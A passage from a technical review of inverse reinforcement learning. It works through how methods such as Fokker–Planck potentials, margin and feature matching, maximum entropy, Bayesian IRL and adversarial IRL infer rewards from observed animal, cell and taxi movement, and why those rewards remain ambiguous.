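The method first estimates p from the trajectories at each time. It then writes φ as a weighted sum of smooth functions, as Brillinger's regression does, but fits the weights to densities instead of velocities. Second derivatives of a noisy density are unreliable, so the method multiplies the equation by smooth test functions and integrates over the whole space, which moves one derivative from the density to the test function. The resulting equations are linear in the weights and in D, so least squares can solve them. Weights are then discarded one at a time, as long as a statistical test shows that each removal barely worsens the fit.

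Once φ and D are known, the rest follows from formulas. Over a time step Δ, the point (s, a) moves to a normal distribution centred on (s, a) + ∇φΔ, with variance 2DΔ in each coordinate. Adding up over the possible next actions gives the transition probabilities. The policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/D), so D acts as the temperature. The reward comes from the inverse Bellman equation:

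R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[Q(s′, a′)]

where E is the average over the next state and action. On the strip, stepping right from the middle cell gives 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, and staying at the water gives 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, which are the correct rewards.

These steps differ in how well established they are:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The density obeys the Fokker–Planck equation | proved, if (s, a) follows the noisy first-order law |
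| φ equals Q | conjectured |
| The policy depends on exp(Q/D) | follows for the long-run density if φ = Q; assumed at earlier times |
| Each Q corresponds to exactly one reward | proved, for fixed transition probabilities, policy and γ |

To prove the last step, we write the values and rewards of all state–action pairs as vectors q and r. The inverse Bellman equation then becomes r = (I − γP)q, where P contains the probabilities of moving from one pair to another. Since γ is below 1 and each row of P sums to 1, I − γP has an inverse, so q and r determine each other.

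This theorem does not support the conjecture, because the equation gives a reward for any φ, whether or not φ is a value. The theorem doesn't determine the discount factor γ either. The densities give the same φ whatever γ the analyst assumes, and each γ then gives a different reward, as each ρ did for the animal walking to water.

### Is the potential a value?

Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto had proved that a density obeying the Fokker–Planck equation moves step by step towards lower free energy. Here, that means a higher sum of the average φ and D times the entropy, a measure of how spread out the density is. Huang and colleagues base their conjecture on an analogy with this result, reasoning that a population of planners likewise moves towards states of higher value. As further evidence, they note that the long-run density gives the same exponential policy that researchers use in entropy-regularised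 reinforcement learning, where agents gain a bonus for acting unpredictably. But the value in that policy includes future bonuses, which their value leaves out.

Planners sometimes move to states of lower value. If transitions are certain, Bellman's equation gives V(s′) = (V(s) − r)/γ, so an agent that collects a large reward can end up in a state of lower value. For example, when γ is 0.9, an agent that collects a reward of 3 in a state of value 10 moves to one of value about 7.8. Similarly, an animal that has just drunk is in a lower-value state until it gets thirsty again. Without noise, φ never falls along a first-order path, whereas value can, so the conjecture can't hold for every Markov decision process.

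Another difficulty is that the diffusion treats the action as a coordinate that moves only a little in a short step, so the next action must be close to the last one. In a Markov decision process, the agent's next action depends on its new state and not on its last action. The two models can have the same long-run density, but they generally differ in how they approach it.

A reward can also take the place of the potential in the Fokker–Planck equation. *On Wasserstein Reinforcement Learning and the Fokker-Planck equation* (2017) uses the equation to describe how a policy changes during training, where p is the probability distribution over actions. Probability drifts up the slope of the immediate reward and diffuses because of an entropy bonus. So whether φ is a reward or a value depends on what the density describes, not on the form of the equation.

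For one class of planning problems, *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, by Dvijotham and Todorov, shows how to recover the policy, value and cost together without conjecture, because the policy determines the other two. In these problems, the agent directly chooses the probabilities of its next state and incurs a control cost for departing from its passive dynamics, the way it would move if it did nothing. Next states with a higher ratio of chosen to passive probability have higher value. This setup is closely related to the planner with jitter above and to the problem Nakano applied to buffalo. The result depends on that form of control cost and on knowing the agent's passive dynamics, which are easier to establish for a machine than for an animal.

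### Synthetic data and cancer cells

Huang and colleagues tested the method on a problem with a known answer. They chose a value function over two state and two action coordinates, each running from −1 to 1, and derived the transition probabilities, policy and reward from it. They then computed how the density would change and used only the densities for the estimation step. The errors in the estimated value function and its slopes fell as they refined the grid from 5 to 17 points per dimension. At 17 points, the recovered value and reward looked close to the true ones.

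The finest grid has 17⁴, or 83,521, points. Memory use grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the method suits problems with few dimensions.

The team built the true transitions and policy by setting φ equal to Q, so the test shows that the estimation works when the conjecture is true but doesn't test the conjecture itself. Even then, the densities predicted from the inferred model were close to the real ones only later on, and the paper describes the early period as much harder to predict. Part of the reason may be that the team generated the data with redrawn actions but fitted a diffusion, in which actions drift.

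The 2023 version also included an experiment on 1,332 MDA-MB-231 breast cancer cells, recorded over 361 time steps. A gradient of the chemical CXCL12 drew the cells to the left. The states were the cells' horizontal and vertical velocities, and the actions were the levels of two signalling proteins, ERK and Akt. The method inferred a high reward for moving left at high speed, and a policy of keeping Akt low while doing so. It also found a reward for some vertical movement, which the direction of the gradient does not explain.

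*Integrating inverse reinforcement learning into data-driven mechanistic computational models* (Kinnunen, Ho and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, presents the leftward reward as agreeing with what biologists know about cells in a chemical gradient. This agreement is weak evidence for a reward. The cells were moving left on average, so their density was higher at leftward velocities, and the fitted φ tends to be high where the density is high. A histogram of the velocities would show the same preference. The later paper also describes the actions as changes in ERK and Akt signalling, while the earlier one describes them as levels.

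The fit uses only densities and assumes no circulation, an assumption that may be wrong for these cells. Kinnunen and colleagues attribute the data to an experiment whose title calls the cells' ERK signalling oscillatory, and a potential cannot produce a regular oscillation. The team also rescaled velocities and protein levels to the same range and then assumed equal noise in every direction, so a different scaling would generally give a different φ.

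Kinnunen and colleagues recognise that many rewards can explain the same cell tracks, and that the problem is worse when the transition probabilities are unknown. They say that building in physical principles reduces the problem, which it does by adding an assumption. They recommend testing inferred rewards with new experiments that change the cells' genes, chemistry or surroundings. Such an experiment could distinguish a reward for moving left from a tendency to move left.

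The estimation step does not require any claim about rewards. *Inference of weak-form partial differential equations describing migration and proliferation mechanisms* applies it to cells of the same line closing a scratch in a cell layer, to estimate equations for how their density spreads and grows.

In the abstract of the October 2025 revision, Huang and colleagues still call the equivalence a conjecture. They no longer mention cancer cells there. They report accurate recovery on synthetic benchmarks and on a modified version of Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must roll back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. In the usual version, the car's position and speed trace widening loops. No potential in those two coordinates can produce such loops, so the result depends on what the modification changed.

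### A reward for gravity

The planners discussed so far choose their velocity, but a Newtonian agent can choose only its acceleration. In *The Reward Function and the Least Cost Principle for Gravitation*, Moreno-Bote (2026) asks what reward would make following the ordinary laws of motion the best choice for such an agent.

In his least cost principle, particles minimise the discounted total of an acceleration cost minus a reward. The cost for each particle is half its mass times its squared acceleration, and the reward R(**x**, **v**) may depend on positions and velocities. For a single particle of mass one, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation makes the best acceleration equal to the slope of the value with respect to velocity. If the acceleration is to equal ∇φ everywhere, the value must be

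V = **v**·∇φ − B(**x**)

where B is any function of position. With B = 0, the value is the rate at which φ rises along the path, instead of φ itself. Putting this back into the equation gives the reward:

R = −**v**ᵀH**v** − |∇φ|²/2 + ρ**v**·∇φ + (**v**·∇B − ρB)

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of φ.

Suppose an animal swings back and forth through a waterhole with acceleration −x. Its Newtonian potential is φ = −x²/2, so the water is an attractor. With B = 0, its reward is v² − x²/2 − ρxv. If ρ is tiny and the animal swings one kilometre each way, the reward is −0.5 at the turning points and +1 as it passes the water at 1 km/h. An observer can infer from the same motion that the animal likes the water, or that it mostly likes speed.

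The function B makes even this reward uncertain. The terms B adds are the continuous-time form of the shaping terms γh(s′) − h(s), which *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) calls potential shaping. In the swinging example, setting B = −x²/(2ρ) replaces the penalty for distance with −xv/ρ without changing the motion. Only the v² term is the same for every B.

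For gravity, the corresponding fixed part of the reward for two bodies is

(G·m₁·m₂·w²/r³)·(1 − 3cos²θ)

where G is the gravitational constant, r is the distance between the bodies, w is their relative speed, and θ is the angle between their relative velocity and the line joining them. Moreno-Bote concludes that gravity favours fast relative motion and nearly circular orbits. The formula makes the first part conditional on the second. Moving at right angles to the joining line gives a factor of +1, while moving straight together or apart gives −2, so speed raises the reward only when θ is between about 55 and 125 degrees. The usual potential, φ = G·m₁·m₂/r, depends on distance alone and is highest when the bodies are close.

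He also proves that the laws of motion are optimal for this reward, provided the product of force and velocity stays bounded. The total cost is a fixed amount, set by the starting position and velocity, plus the discounted sum of squared departures from the law of motion. In simulations with three bodies, he changed the force from 1/r² to 1/r^(2+ε), with ε between −0.2 and 0.2, and the cost was lowest at ε = 0. This is a check on the algebra, because he derived the reward from the 1/r² law. If he had derived it from another force law, the cost would have been lowest at that law instead.

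Planets move optimally under some reward but do not plan, so finding a reward that makes an object's motion optimal is not evidence that the object has goals. The reward also depends on the form of the acceleration cost. Moreno-Bote derives that form from symmetry requirements, one of which is that the change in cost when bodies start to interact must be the same in every uniformly accelerating frame. The argument applies to a closed system of particles. It may not apply to an animal, which pushes against the ground and whose effort may depend on the slope, the wind and how tired it is.

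The slowing animal shows how far apart the two readings can be. Under the Newtonian law without friction, its acceleration of +x gave φ = x²/2, which made the water a repeller. Moreno-Bote's formula turns the same law into the reward

R = −v² − x²/2 + ρxv

For small ρ, this reward is highest when the animal stands still at the water. The walk x₀·e^(−t) is optimal for this reward, so the same recorded positions are consistent with both a force away from the water and a preference for being there.

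The two accounts agree only for that walk. From most other starts, the Newtonian particle accelerates away from the water, which violates the condition in Moreno-Bote's proof unless ρ is above 2. With ρ close to zero, the planner's best acceleration is −x − 2v. This equals the particle's acceleration, +x, whenever v = −x, which holds throughout the observed walk. If both start from rest one kilometre from the water, after an hour the planner is 0.74 kilometres from it and the particle is 1.54 kilometres away.

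## How inverse reinforcement learning selects a reward

The planners in the last section had a known penalty on speed or acceleration, so the analyst could use a formula to calculate their reward from their movement. IRL usually has no such formula, so the analyst searches among the rewards that could explain the behaviour. There are many of these, so the analyst also needs a rule for choosing one.

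### From positions to states and actions

The search requires a set of states, a record of the actions taken in them, and transition probabilities. A tracking collar records none of these. An analyst can create the states by laying a grid over the map, and can then read an action off each change of cell. With cells one kilometre wide and hourly fixes, a morning's record might look like this:

| Time | Km east, km north | Cell (state) | Action |
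|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | 0.3, 0.4 | (0, 0) | east |
| 07:00 | 1.2, 0.6 | (1, 0) | north |
| 08:00 | 1.4, 1.7 | (1, 1) | stay |
| 09:00 | 1.9, 1.6 | (1, 1) | east |
| 10:00 | 2.1, 1.5 | (2, 1) | not yet known |

The conversion loses information. Between 08:00 and 09:00 the animal moved half a kilometre, which counts as staying, and in the next hour it moved about 220 metres, which counts as a step east. Smaller cells would lose less, but the animal would cross several in an hour, so the analyst would need a longer list of actions. The animal also took two different actions in cell (1, 1), so no policy that always takes the same action in a given cell can reproduce the record.

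The transition probabilities must also cover actions the animal did not take, because a choice is informative only by comparison with the alternatives. On firm ground, the analyst can assume that every step succeeds. If steps can fail, a change of cell no longer reliably reveals the action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) uses a simulated grid with five actions (four directions and staying), where a tenth of all moves are random. An attempted step east therefore succeeds 92 per cent of the time, and an observer who inferred actions from changes in position would get the other 8 per cent wrong.

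### The widest margin

Ng and Russell's original method assumes that the agent's whole policy is known and optimal. Write the rewards of all states as a vector r, and let P\* hold the transition probabilities under the agent's own actions. The values are then v = r + γP\*v, which gives v = (I − γP\*)⁻¹r. The policy is optimal if no other action a, with transition probabilities Pₐ, leads to states of higher value:

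(P\* − Pₐ)(I − γP\*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

This is a set of linear inequalities in r. On the three-cell strip with γ = 0.9, let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the cells' rewards, in order from the far cell to the waterhole. Walking to the water and staying there is optimal whenever r₃ ≥ r₂ and r₁ ≤ 0.1r₂ + 0.9r₃. The true reward (0, 0, 1) meets both conditions, but so do (0, 0, 0), (5, 5, 5) and (0.5, −3, 1).

To choose among them, Ng and Russell look for a reward that makes the agent's actions better than the alternatives by as much as possible, with a penalty on large rewards. The quantity to maximise is

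Σₛ [value reached by the agent's action − value reached by the next best action] − λ Σₛ |r(s)|

with every reward kept between −r_max and r_max. On the strip, if steps off the end don't count as actions, the first sum comes to −r₁ − 1.9r₂ + 2.9r₃. With r_max = 1, the answer depends on λ:

| Penalty λ | Far cell | Middle cell | Waterhole |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 to 1.9 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
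| 1.9 to 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| above 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhu and colleagues prove that the inferred reward is zero everywhere once the penalty λ exceeds some threshold, and they suggest setting λ just below that threshold to get the simplest reward. On the strip this returns the true reward, but only because the true reward is simple. If the middle cell were full of thorns and had a reward of −1, the animal would walk the same way and the method would still assign that cell a reward of zero.

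They rewrote the problem so that a standard solver can handle it in about 30 lines of code. It took 1.65 seconds on a 16 by 16 grid, while they said other IRL methods take minutes on problems of that size. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match up to scale and a random reward would score about 0. The two rewards had the same best action in 94 per cent of cells. The constraints make the expert's action optimal everywhere, so in the other 6 per cent the top actions are presumably almost equally good.

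The method fails when an animal goes back and forth. If the animal crosses the middle cell in both directions and always heads inwards from the far cell, the three values must be equal. The reward is then the same everywhere, and the penalty sets it to zero. Zhu and colleagues deal with this by cutting the record into stretches with one subgoal each and requiring optimality only among the cells visited in that stretch. They demonstrate it on a simulated snake in a 48 by 48 grid, chasing a reward that jumps to a new cell each time the snake reaches it. They gave the method the jump times. With a real animal, the analyst would have to work out from the track when the animal stopped wanting water.

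### Matching feature counts

A separate reward for every cell says nothing about cells elsewhere. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each state by a few features f(s), such as whether it has cover, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum w·f(s). The value of a policy π is then w·μ(π), where

μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ f(sₜ)]

is the discounted count of each feature that the policy collects. Two policies with the same feature counts have the same value whatever the weights are, so a learner can equal the expert without knowing what the expert values.

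Their algorithm starts a list with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weight vector w, of length at most 1, under which the expert outperforms every policy on the list by the widest margin. It then adds the best policy for those weights to the list and repeats until the margin falls below a tolerance ε. Some mixture of the listed policies then has feature counts within ε of the expert's, and its value under the true weights is also within ε of the expert's.

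Suppose an animal has three routes to water. A route counts as open if it crosses open ground:

| Route | Length | Open ground | Share of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 km | yes | 20% |
| B | 3 km | no | 60% |
| C | 4 km | no | 20% |

Without discounting, the animal's average trip is 3.0 km long and crosses open ground 0.2 times. Only the animal's own mixture of routes, 20, 60 and 20 per cent, has these averages, so the algorithm copies its behaviour exactly. But route C is never the best choice for an agent that dislikes walking. Once the algorithm has A and B on its list, its next weights make distance and open ground equally desirable, and C is the best route under those weights. The mixture therefore contains a policy for an animal that likes long, exposed walks. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the true reward and the guarantee covers only performance.

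The guarantee can also require a lot of data. With two features, γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, no policy can collect more than 10. By their formula, about 1,750 recorded trajectories are enough to come within 1 of the expert's total with 95 per cent confidence. Fewer may be enough in practice. In *Apprenticeship learning using linear programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) later made the computation up to 100 times faster by posing it as a linear programme, so convex methods in this field long predate the 2025 solver.

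### Maximum entropy

Margin methods look for a reward under which the recorded behaviour scores higher than every alternative. As Rawat and Rust recount, Brian Ziebart and co-workers objected that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and that the features always leave out something the expert cared about. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, instead assigns a probability to every trajectory.

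Let f(ζ) be the feature totals of a trajectory ζ, and f̄ their average over the recorded trajectories. Many distributions P(ζ) have the average f̄. The method takes the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ P ln P, which is the most spread out and so adds the least beyond the data. Setting the derivative of the entropy to zero, with a multiplier θ for each feature and one more to make the probabilities sum to 1, gives

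P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ))/Z, where Z = Σ exp(θ·f(ζ))

The multipliers θ are the reward weights. A trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its total reward, so trajectories with equal totals are equally likely.

The weights can also be found by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the θ that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. The average log-likelihood is θ·f̄ − ln Z. Differentiating ln Z gives Σ f(ζ)·exp(θ·f(ζ))/Z, which is the average of f under the model, so the gradient is

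f̄ − E[f(ζ)]

or observed features minus expected features. The analyst raises the weight of any feature that the animal collects more often than the model predicts, and lowers the weight of any that it collects less often. The log-likelihood has no false peaks, because its second derivative is minus the covariance of the features.

For the three routes, let a be the cost per kilometre and b the cost of taking an open route. The route costs are 2a + b, 3a and 4a. The fit proceeds roughly like this:

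| a | b | Predicted shares of A, B, C | Mean length | Open routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 3.0 km | 33% |
| 0 | 0.69 | 20%, 40%, 40% | 3.2 km | 20% |
| 1.10 | 2.20 | 20%, 60%, 20% | 3.0 km | 20% |

With a and b at zero, the model predicts too much travel over open ground, so b rises. That shifts predicted trips to the longer routes, so a must rise too, and then b again. The values in the last row are exact. Route B is three times as common as C and one kilometre shorter, so a = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. B is also three times as common as A, so b − a = ln 3 and b ≈ 2.20. If the shares came from 50 trips, the standard errors would be about 0.37 for a and 0.58 for b.

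Without route C, the animal would take A on a quarter of its trips and B on the rest. Those frequencies determine only that b − a = 1.10. Raising both a and b by 1 adds 3 to the cost of each route, because A has two kilometres and one open stretch while B has three kilometres. An animal that minds only open ground (a = 0, b = 1.10) would therefore make the same choices as one that hates walking (a = 5, b = 6.10). Telling them apart requires including C, the long route that the animal rarely uses.

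Three routes give only two independent shares, which two costs can always fit, so these data cannot test the model. Predictions for a new route depend on the choice of features. Suppose an open route of 1 km appears. With a flat cost of 2.20 for open ground, the model predicts that 37.5 per cent of trips will use it. With a cost of 1.10 per kilometre of open ground, which fits the same data, it predicts 64 per cent.

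Ziebart's team fitted the model to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from Pittsburgh taxis. Hussain's lecture slides on that work, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give its route-matching score as 78.79 per cent, compared with 77.30 for a Bayesian-style model, 75.29 for a maximum-margin model and 72.38 for one based on travel time. All the learned rewards scored higher than the travel-time model, but the rule for choosing the reward changed the score by only a few points.

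### A prior over rewards

When the data leave a line of equally good costs, as with routes A and B, a prior can choose a point on it. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a probability distribution over rewards and update it:

P(r | data) ∝ P(data | r)·P(r)

The result is a range of plausible rewards. With only routes A and B and a great many trips, the range narrows to the line b − a = 1.10, and the prior alone determines which points on that line are most probable. A bell-shaped prior centred on zero, equally wide for both costs, puts the peak at a = −0.55 and b = 0.55, where the negative cost implies that the animal enjoys walking. A prior that rules out negative costs and favours small ones would put the peak at a = 0 and b = 1.10. More trips would not show which pair of costs is right.

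The margin method also has an implicit prior. Rawat and Rust note that Ng and Russell's answer is the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which peaks sharply at zero and so amounts to assuming that most places have no reward.

The likelihood in Bayesian IRL makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its ordinary state-action value Q, perhaps after scaling Q. This treats noise as mistakes that the agent does not expect to make again, and it gives different answers from maximum entropy. Suppose an animal reaches a fork where the left path leads straight to water and the right path soon splits into two that also lead there. If all three routes give the same total reward, left and right have equal ordinary values, so Bayesian IRL gives the left route a probability of 1/2 and each right-hand route 1/4. Maximum entropy gives each route 1/3. If the two right-hand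 routes differ only in which side of a bush they pass, 1/2 for the left route seems the better prediction.

### The soft Bellman equation

Listing every trajectory is impossible on a map of any size. The soft Bellman equation does the same calculation one step at a time. Let κ be the temperature. Then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = κ ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/κ)

and the agent takes action a with probability exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/κ). The only change from the ordinary equation is that a smooth function replaces the maximum over actions. The smooth function is never below the maximum, and exceeds it by at most κ times the logarithm of the number of actions. As κ falls to zero, the ordinary equation returns. At the fork, with κ = 1 and no discounting, the second division adds ln 2 to the value of going right, so the animal goes right with probability 2/3, as maximum entropy requires.

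On the strip, with κ = 1 and steps off the end again left out, the figures are:

| | Far cell | Middle cell | Waterhole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| Soft value | 12.0 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| Steps left | – | 12% | 31% |
| Stays | 30% | 28% | 69% |
| Steps right | 70% | 60% | – |

This animal leaves the water about once every three hours and drifts back, even though the model doesn't include thirst. An analyst who sees an animal come and go can therefore attribute the movement to a changing need or to noise around a fixed reward, and the choice affects the inferred reward.

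To fit the reward, the analyst repeatedly solves the soft Bellman equation for the current weights, runs the resulting policy forward to get the expected feature counts, and adjusts the weights by the difference between the expected and observed counts. These methods were slow because each round required solving a whole planning problem.

When transitions are uncertain, the exponential formula for whole trajectories treats chance outcomes as if the animal could choose them. Suppose a ford leads to a total reward of 0 or 4 with equal chances, while a bridge always gives 2. If trajectories are weighted by their probability of occurring times exp(reward), the ford's weight is (e⁰ + e⁴)/2 ≈ 27.8 and the bridge's is e² ≈ 7.4, so the model predicts the ford 79 per cent of the time. In 2010 Ziebart and co-workers replaced the entropy of trajectories with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness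 in the agent's own choices. This leads to the soft Bellman equation above, which at κ = 1 predicts the ford and the bridge 50 per cent of the time each.

Soft values can also show where an agent is heading. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used data from over 25 taxi drivers to predict the next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination given part of a route. If each destination has its own soft values, a stretch of movement supports a destination to the extent that it raises the soft value of reaching it. Suppose an animal's last kilometre raised its soft value for reaching water by 1.1 and lowered the one for reaching shade by the same amount. With κ = 1 and no discounting, that kilometre is e^2.2, or about nine, times as likely for an animal going to water as for one going to shade.

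### Two explanations of the same noise

Dynamic discrete choice, an econometric model, represents what only the agent knows as a shock, an amount added to each action's reward. The agent takes the action with the highest total. Kang proves in two parts that this is the same model as maximum-entropy IRL.

Suppose the actions have values x₁, x₂, … and each value receives an independent shock from a Gumbel distribution with scale 1, shifted to have mean zero. Before that shift, the probability that every total (value plus shock) lies below y is the product of the terms exp(−e^(xᵢ − y)), which equals exp(−e^(−y)·Σe^(xᵢ)), so the largest total also has a Gumbel distribution. After the shift, its mean is ln Σe^(xᵢ), and action i has the largest total with probability e^(xᵢ)/Σe^(xⱼ).

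A second agent has no shocks but gains a bonus equal to the entropy of its choice probabilities q, so it maximises Σqᵢxᵢ − Σqᵢ ln qᵢ. Setting the derivative to zero gives qᵢ = e^(xᵢ)/Σe^(xⱼ), and the maximum is ln Σe^(xᵢ). Both agents therefore obey the soft Bellman equation with κ = 1. The equation has only one solution, so the agents have the same policy and produce the same distribution of trajectories.

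In the three-route example, the average reward of a trip is −3.74 and the soft value is −2.79, which is 0.95 higher. The econometric model treats this difference as what the animal gains on average from private reasons, such as good grass along route C that day, whereas maximum-entropy IRL treats it as a liking for variety. Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason for an agent to care about the entropy of its policy, which favours the econometric interpretation for animals and people. The distinction would matter for estimating what the animal would lose if route C were closed.

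### Continuous movement

A grid becomes impractical when the state has many dimensions. A four-jointed robot arm has eight, an angle and a speed for each joint, so dividing each dimension into ten levels would give 100 million states. From the early 2010s, researchers avoided the grid by approximating Z, the sum over all possible trajectories.

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, replace the total reward near the recorded path with a quadratic function of the actions. If g is the slope of the total reward at the recorded actions, H the matrix of its second derivatives and d the number of action coordinates, the approximate log-likelihood is

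½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ln|−H| − (d/2)·ln 2π

The likelihood of the recorded path is high when the path lies close to a peak of the reward (small gradient g) and the peak is sharp (large −H, where H is the Hessian). Suppose an animal chooses its distance u from a river, with reward −(k/2)(u − c)². The likelihood is then a normal distribution with mean c and variance 1/k. If the animal keeps 200 metres away on average, with a standard deviation of 50 metres, then c, the distance it prefers, is 0.2 km, and k, the strength of that preference, is 400 per square kilometre.

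The method requires only that small changes to the path would make it worse. Levine and Koltun give the example of a driver who takes every turn perfectly on a poor route. The method can therefore tolerate bad planning, but it discards information about the choice between routes. For the three routes, it would use how the animal walked each one, but not the fact that the animal chose B three times as often as A.

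Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate Z from M sampled trajectories, where trajectory ζⱼ has cost c(ζⱼ) and q(ζⱼ) is the probability of sampling it:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(−c(ζⱼ))/q(ζⱼ)

The samples must include the trajectories that contribute most to Z. Suppose q picks route A 98 per cent of the time. Ten samples will most likely all be A, which gives an estimate of Z ≈ 0.013 when the true value is 0.062. Finn and colleagues therefore update the cost after each batch, then train the sampling policy to favour lower-cost trajectories while keeping some randomness, so that q approaches the ideal, which is proportional to exp(−c). The cost could now be a neural network working on raw states, and the robot did not need a model of its own dynamics. They tested the method on two real manipulation tasks, including placing a dish in a rack. Someone must run trial trajectories,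 which is possible with a robot but not with a wild buffalo.

Adversarial methods replace the estimate of Z with a classifier that learns to tell the expert's recorded steps from those of a learner, while the learner trains to fool it. In Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL, 2016), a perfect learner leaves the classifier guessing at 1/2 everywhere, so, as Kang points out, the finished classifier contains no reward. Adversarial IRL, from Fu and co-workers, gives the classifier the form

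D = exp(F)/(exp(F) + π(a | s)), with F = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where g is meant to be the reward and h a shaping function. When D is 1/2, F equals ln π(a | s), the logarithm of the expert's action probability. The training thus recovers something the analyst could have estimated by counting actions, and the split into g and h is unique only under restrictive conditions, one being that the reward depends on the state alone. It can still be useful. Rawat and Rust describe a simulated four-legged ant that lost the use of two legs. The policy learned by GAIL failed completely, while a new policy trained on the reward from adversarial IRL learned to crawl.

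### Removing the planning loop

Much of the work of 2025 and 2026 tries to recover a reward without solving a planning problem for every candidate. Economists had a way to do this in 1993. Hotz and Miller used the fact that action frequencies reveal differences in value directly:

κ·ln[π(a | s)/π(a′ | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

In the middle cell of the strip, the noisy animal steps right five times as often as left, so stepping right is worth about 1.6 more than stepping left. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the analyst can then solve a few sets of linear equations once and search for the weights without planning again. Rawat and Rust report that Oğuz and Bray (2026) also avoid repeated planning by rewriting the Bellman equation, and that they estimate such models up to 1,000 times faster, even with neural-network rewards.

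Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, use a continuous counterpart of Hotz and Miller's formula. They train a diffusion policy, a model that imitates the expert by turning random noise into actions step by step. The model learns the slope of the log-probability with respect to the action, which is proportional to the slope of Q. The method first fits Q to these slopes. Because slopes don't determine the level of Q, just as they don't determine the level of a fitted potential φ, the method then estimates an offset for each state. It uses the soft Bellman equation to compute the reward. On simulated mazes and robot-manipulation tasks, Chen and colleagues report training two to three times faster than the fastest alternatives in most settings, with rewards at least as good as those of the best earlier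 methods.

Their method is also offline: it learns from a fixed record without running new trials. Anyone studying wild animals needs this, but it creates a statistical problem. Suppose a step with no reward leads to a state of value 10 or a state of value 8, with equal chances. With γ = 0.9, the correct Q is 8.1. Each recorded step shows only one outcome, so the right side of the Bellman equation is either 9 or 7.2, and the squared error averages 0.81 even though Q is correct. An estimator that minimises this error can reduce it by making the two values more alike. This bias would flatten the differences that the analyst wants to measure, and more data does not remove it.

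GLADIUS, a 2025 estimator by Kang and co-workers, trains a second neural network to predict the average value of the next state and uses that prediction to subtract the excess. It combines the likelihood of the recorded actions and the corrected error in a single objective, so it needs neither a transition model nor an inner planning loop. The estimator's error shrinks in proportion to 1/T + 1/N for T training steps and N observations, provided the networks can represent the true functions. Rawat and Rust call this the first such guarantee for methods that minimise squared Bellman errors.

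GLADIUS also needs the analyst to know the reward for one action in each state. In Rust's study of bus maintenance, that action was replacing the engine, which had a known price. Lee and co-workers (2026), who applied adversarial IRL to readers of serial fiction, similarly set the reward for giving up the story to zero. For an animal, the analyst might set the reward for resting to zero, but that assumes an hour's rest is worth as much in full sun as in the shade.

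## What perfect data leaves undetermined

Even a better estimator than GLADIUS would need some outside information about the reward. Suppose the observer watches forever, makes no measurement errors and knows the rule that leads from the agent's reward to its behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that if the agent keeps returning to every state and trying every action, counts then give its policy and the transition probabilities exactly. Many different rewards would still be consistent with that policy and those probabilities.

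### Four sources of ambiguity

An agent with the same reward everywhere has no reason to prefer any action, so a constant reward explains any behaviour if the only assumption is that the agent always takes a best action. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that no number of further experiments can rule it out. If the agent is instead assumed to choose noisily, a constant reward would make it choose evenly between two actions, so a clear preference shows that the reward varies. But adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the agent's choices at any noise level.

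The second ambiguity is scale. Doubling every reward doesn't change the behaviour of an agent that never errs. A noisy agent with doubled rewards would pick the better action more reliably, but doubling its temperature too would cancel the effect. Behaviour therefore determines only the ratio of reward to temperature. Amin and Singh regard added constants and scale as a choice of units, since the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) lead to the same best actions in every possible environment. They call this representational ambiguity, to distinguish it from experimental ambiguity, which another experiment could resolve.

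Shaping functions are the third source of ambiguity. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adding γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward preserves the best policies whatever the transition probabilities are. When the transition probabilities are fixed, even more rewards fit the behaviour of an agent that never errs. On the three-cell strip, a reward had to satisfy only two inequalities to fit, and most of the variation among the rewards that did is not shaping. The set of all rewards that fit the behaviour is called the feasible reward set, and for perfect optimisers it is a region with flat sides.

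Finally, an observer learns nothing from behaviour about states the agent never visits. An animal that starts at the waterhole and always acts optimally stays there, so the observer never learns what it would do in the other two cells. A noisy animal eventually visits every cell it can reach, but never the cells beyond a river it cannot cross. Cao and colleagues also point out that if the agent leaves a state and can never re-enter it, adding a constant to the rewards of that state alone does not change the agent's behaviour, because it collects the constant whatever it does.

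### Any value function will do

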